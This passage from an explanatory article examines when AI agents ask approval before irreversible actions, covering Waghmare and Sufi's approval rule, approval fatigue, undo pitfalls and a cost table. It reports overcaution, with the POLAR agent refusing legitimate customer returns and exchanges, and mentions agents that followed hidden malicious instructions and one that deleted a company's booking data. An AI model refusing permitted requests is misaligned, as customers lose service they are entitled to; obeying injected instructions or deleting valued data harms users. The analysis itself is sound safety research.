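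Reading can matter in ordinary software too, because an agent that has read private data can leak it. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's system therefore treats every tool that could send data out as irreversible unless the user has approved the destination.

The researchers checked this on recordings of agents that had followed malicious instructions hidden in their material. They could identify the harmful action in 29 runs. Their system would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simple rule of asking before every change would have caught 18. The system would have caught the other 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a way for data to leave.

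### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule assumes that people read each question and answer it correctly, but people who see the same prompt all day tend to approve it without reading it. The tests described here do not measure this tendency. POLAR used simulated customers, and Waghmare and Sufi only counted the points in recorded runs where prompts would have appeared.

Those counts suggest the problem would be serious. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, slightly more often than a rule of asking before every change (1,895). Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have had no prompt. Saving a copy before changing a file, where their conditions allowed it, would have removed only one of the 1,904 prompts.

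In another invented example, an agent takes 200 permanent actions a day, and each mistake carries a penalty of 1,000 points. Ten of the actions have a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and the other 190 have a 0.2 per cent chance. Under the rule, the agent asks about all 200. The user catches 90 per cent of mistakes when asked ten questions a day, but only 20 per cent when asked 200.

| Policy | Cost of questions | Expected cost of mistakes | Total |
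|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 580 | 580 |
| Ask about all 200 | 200 | 464 | 664 |
| Ask about the riskiest ten | 10 | 400 | 410 |

Applying the rule to every action is worse here than never asking. Each question uses up attention that the user may need for the next, so the agent has to consider its questions together.

Fixed labels are another weakness, because the effect of an action depends on its context. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether browsers restore unsaved text after someone closes a tab and reopens it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a simple text box, while Safari did not. None of the three restored it in a richer editor. A single label for "close tab" would be wrong in some of these cases.

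Even an exact undo can do harm if somebody else has been working in the meantime. When an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. Merging the versions instead removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged so that a person could decide. An agent should therefore check for later changes before it uses the undo it prepared.

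A permanent action may also be what the user wants. With one model, POLAR most often refused attempts to return delivered goods (150 times) and to exchange them (103 times). The description marked returns as having external effects, and POLAR refused them without considering whether the customer had asked for them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that customers may legitimately want returns and exchanges, so these refusals probably explain part of the shop's lower scores.

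The rule for asking handles this better, because it depends on how likely the action is to be wrong as well as on how permanent it is. If a customer has clearly asked to return a particular pair of shoes, the action is unlikely to be wrong and the agent can go ahead. But the rule's preference for backups fails when the user wants the change to be irreversible, as with Alice's passport scans.

### Risk labels, not evidence of preferences

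None of these systems treats irreversibility as evidence of what people want. Waghmare and Sufi, Zhai and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues use it to measure how bad a mistake could be. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot learns about preferences only from the user's answers, so it would learn nothing from a carpet that the household had kept spotless for years.

An agent could use such evidence to estimate its doubt. The PocketOS volume held three months of bookings, and the company had backups of it. People make backups mainly to prevent loss, so the backups were good evidence that somebody wanted to keep the data. An agent that had checked for these signs would have had much more than 0.1 per cent doubt about the deletion. It would have had little reason to hesitate before deleting an empty volume it had created itself that morning.

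The mere survival of a file is much weaker evidence than the survival of Alice's vase, because people usually leave a file on the disk even when they don't care about it.
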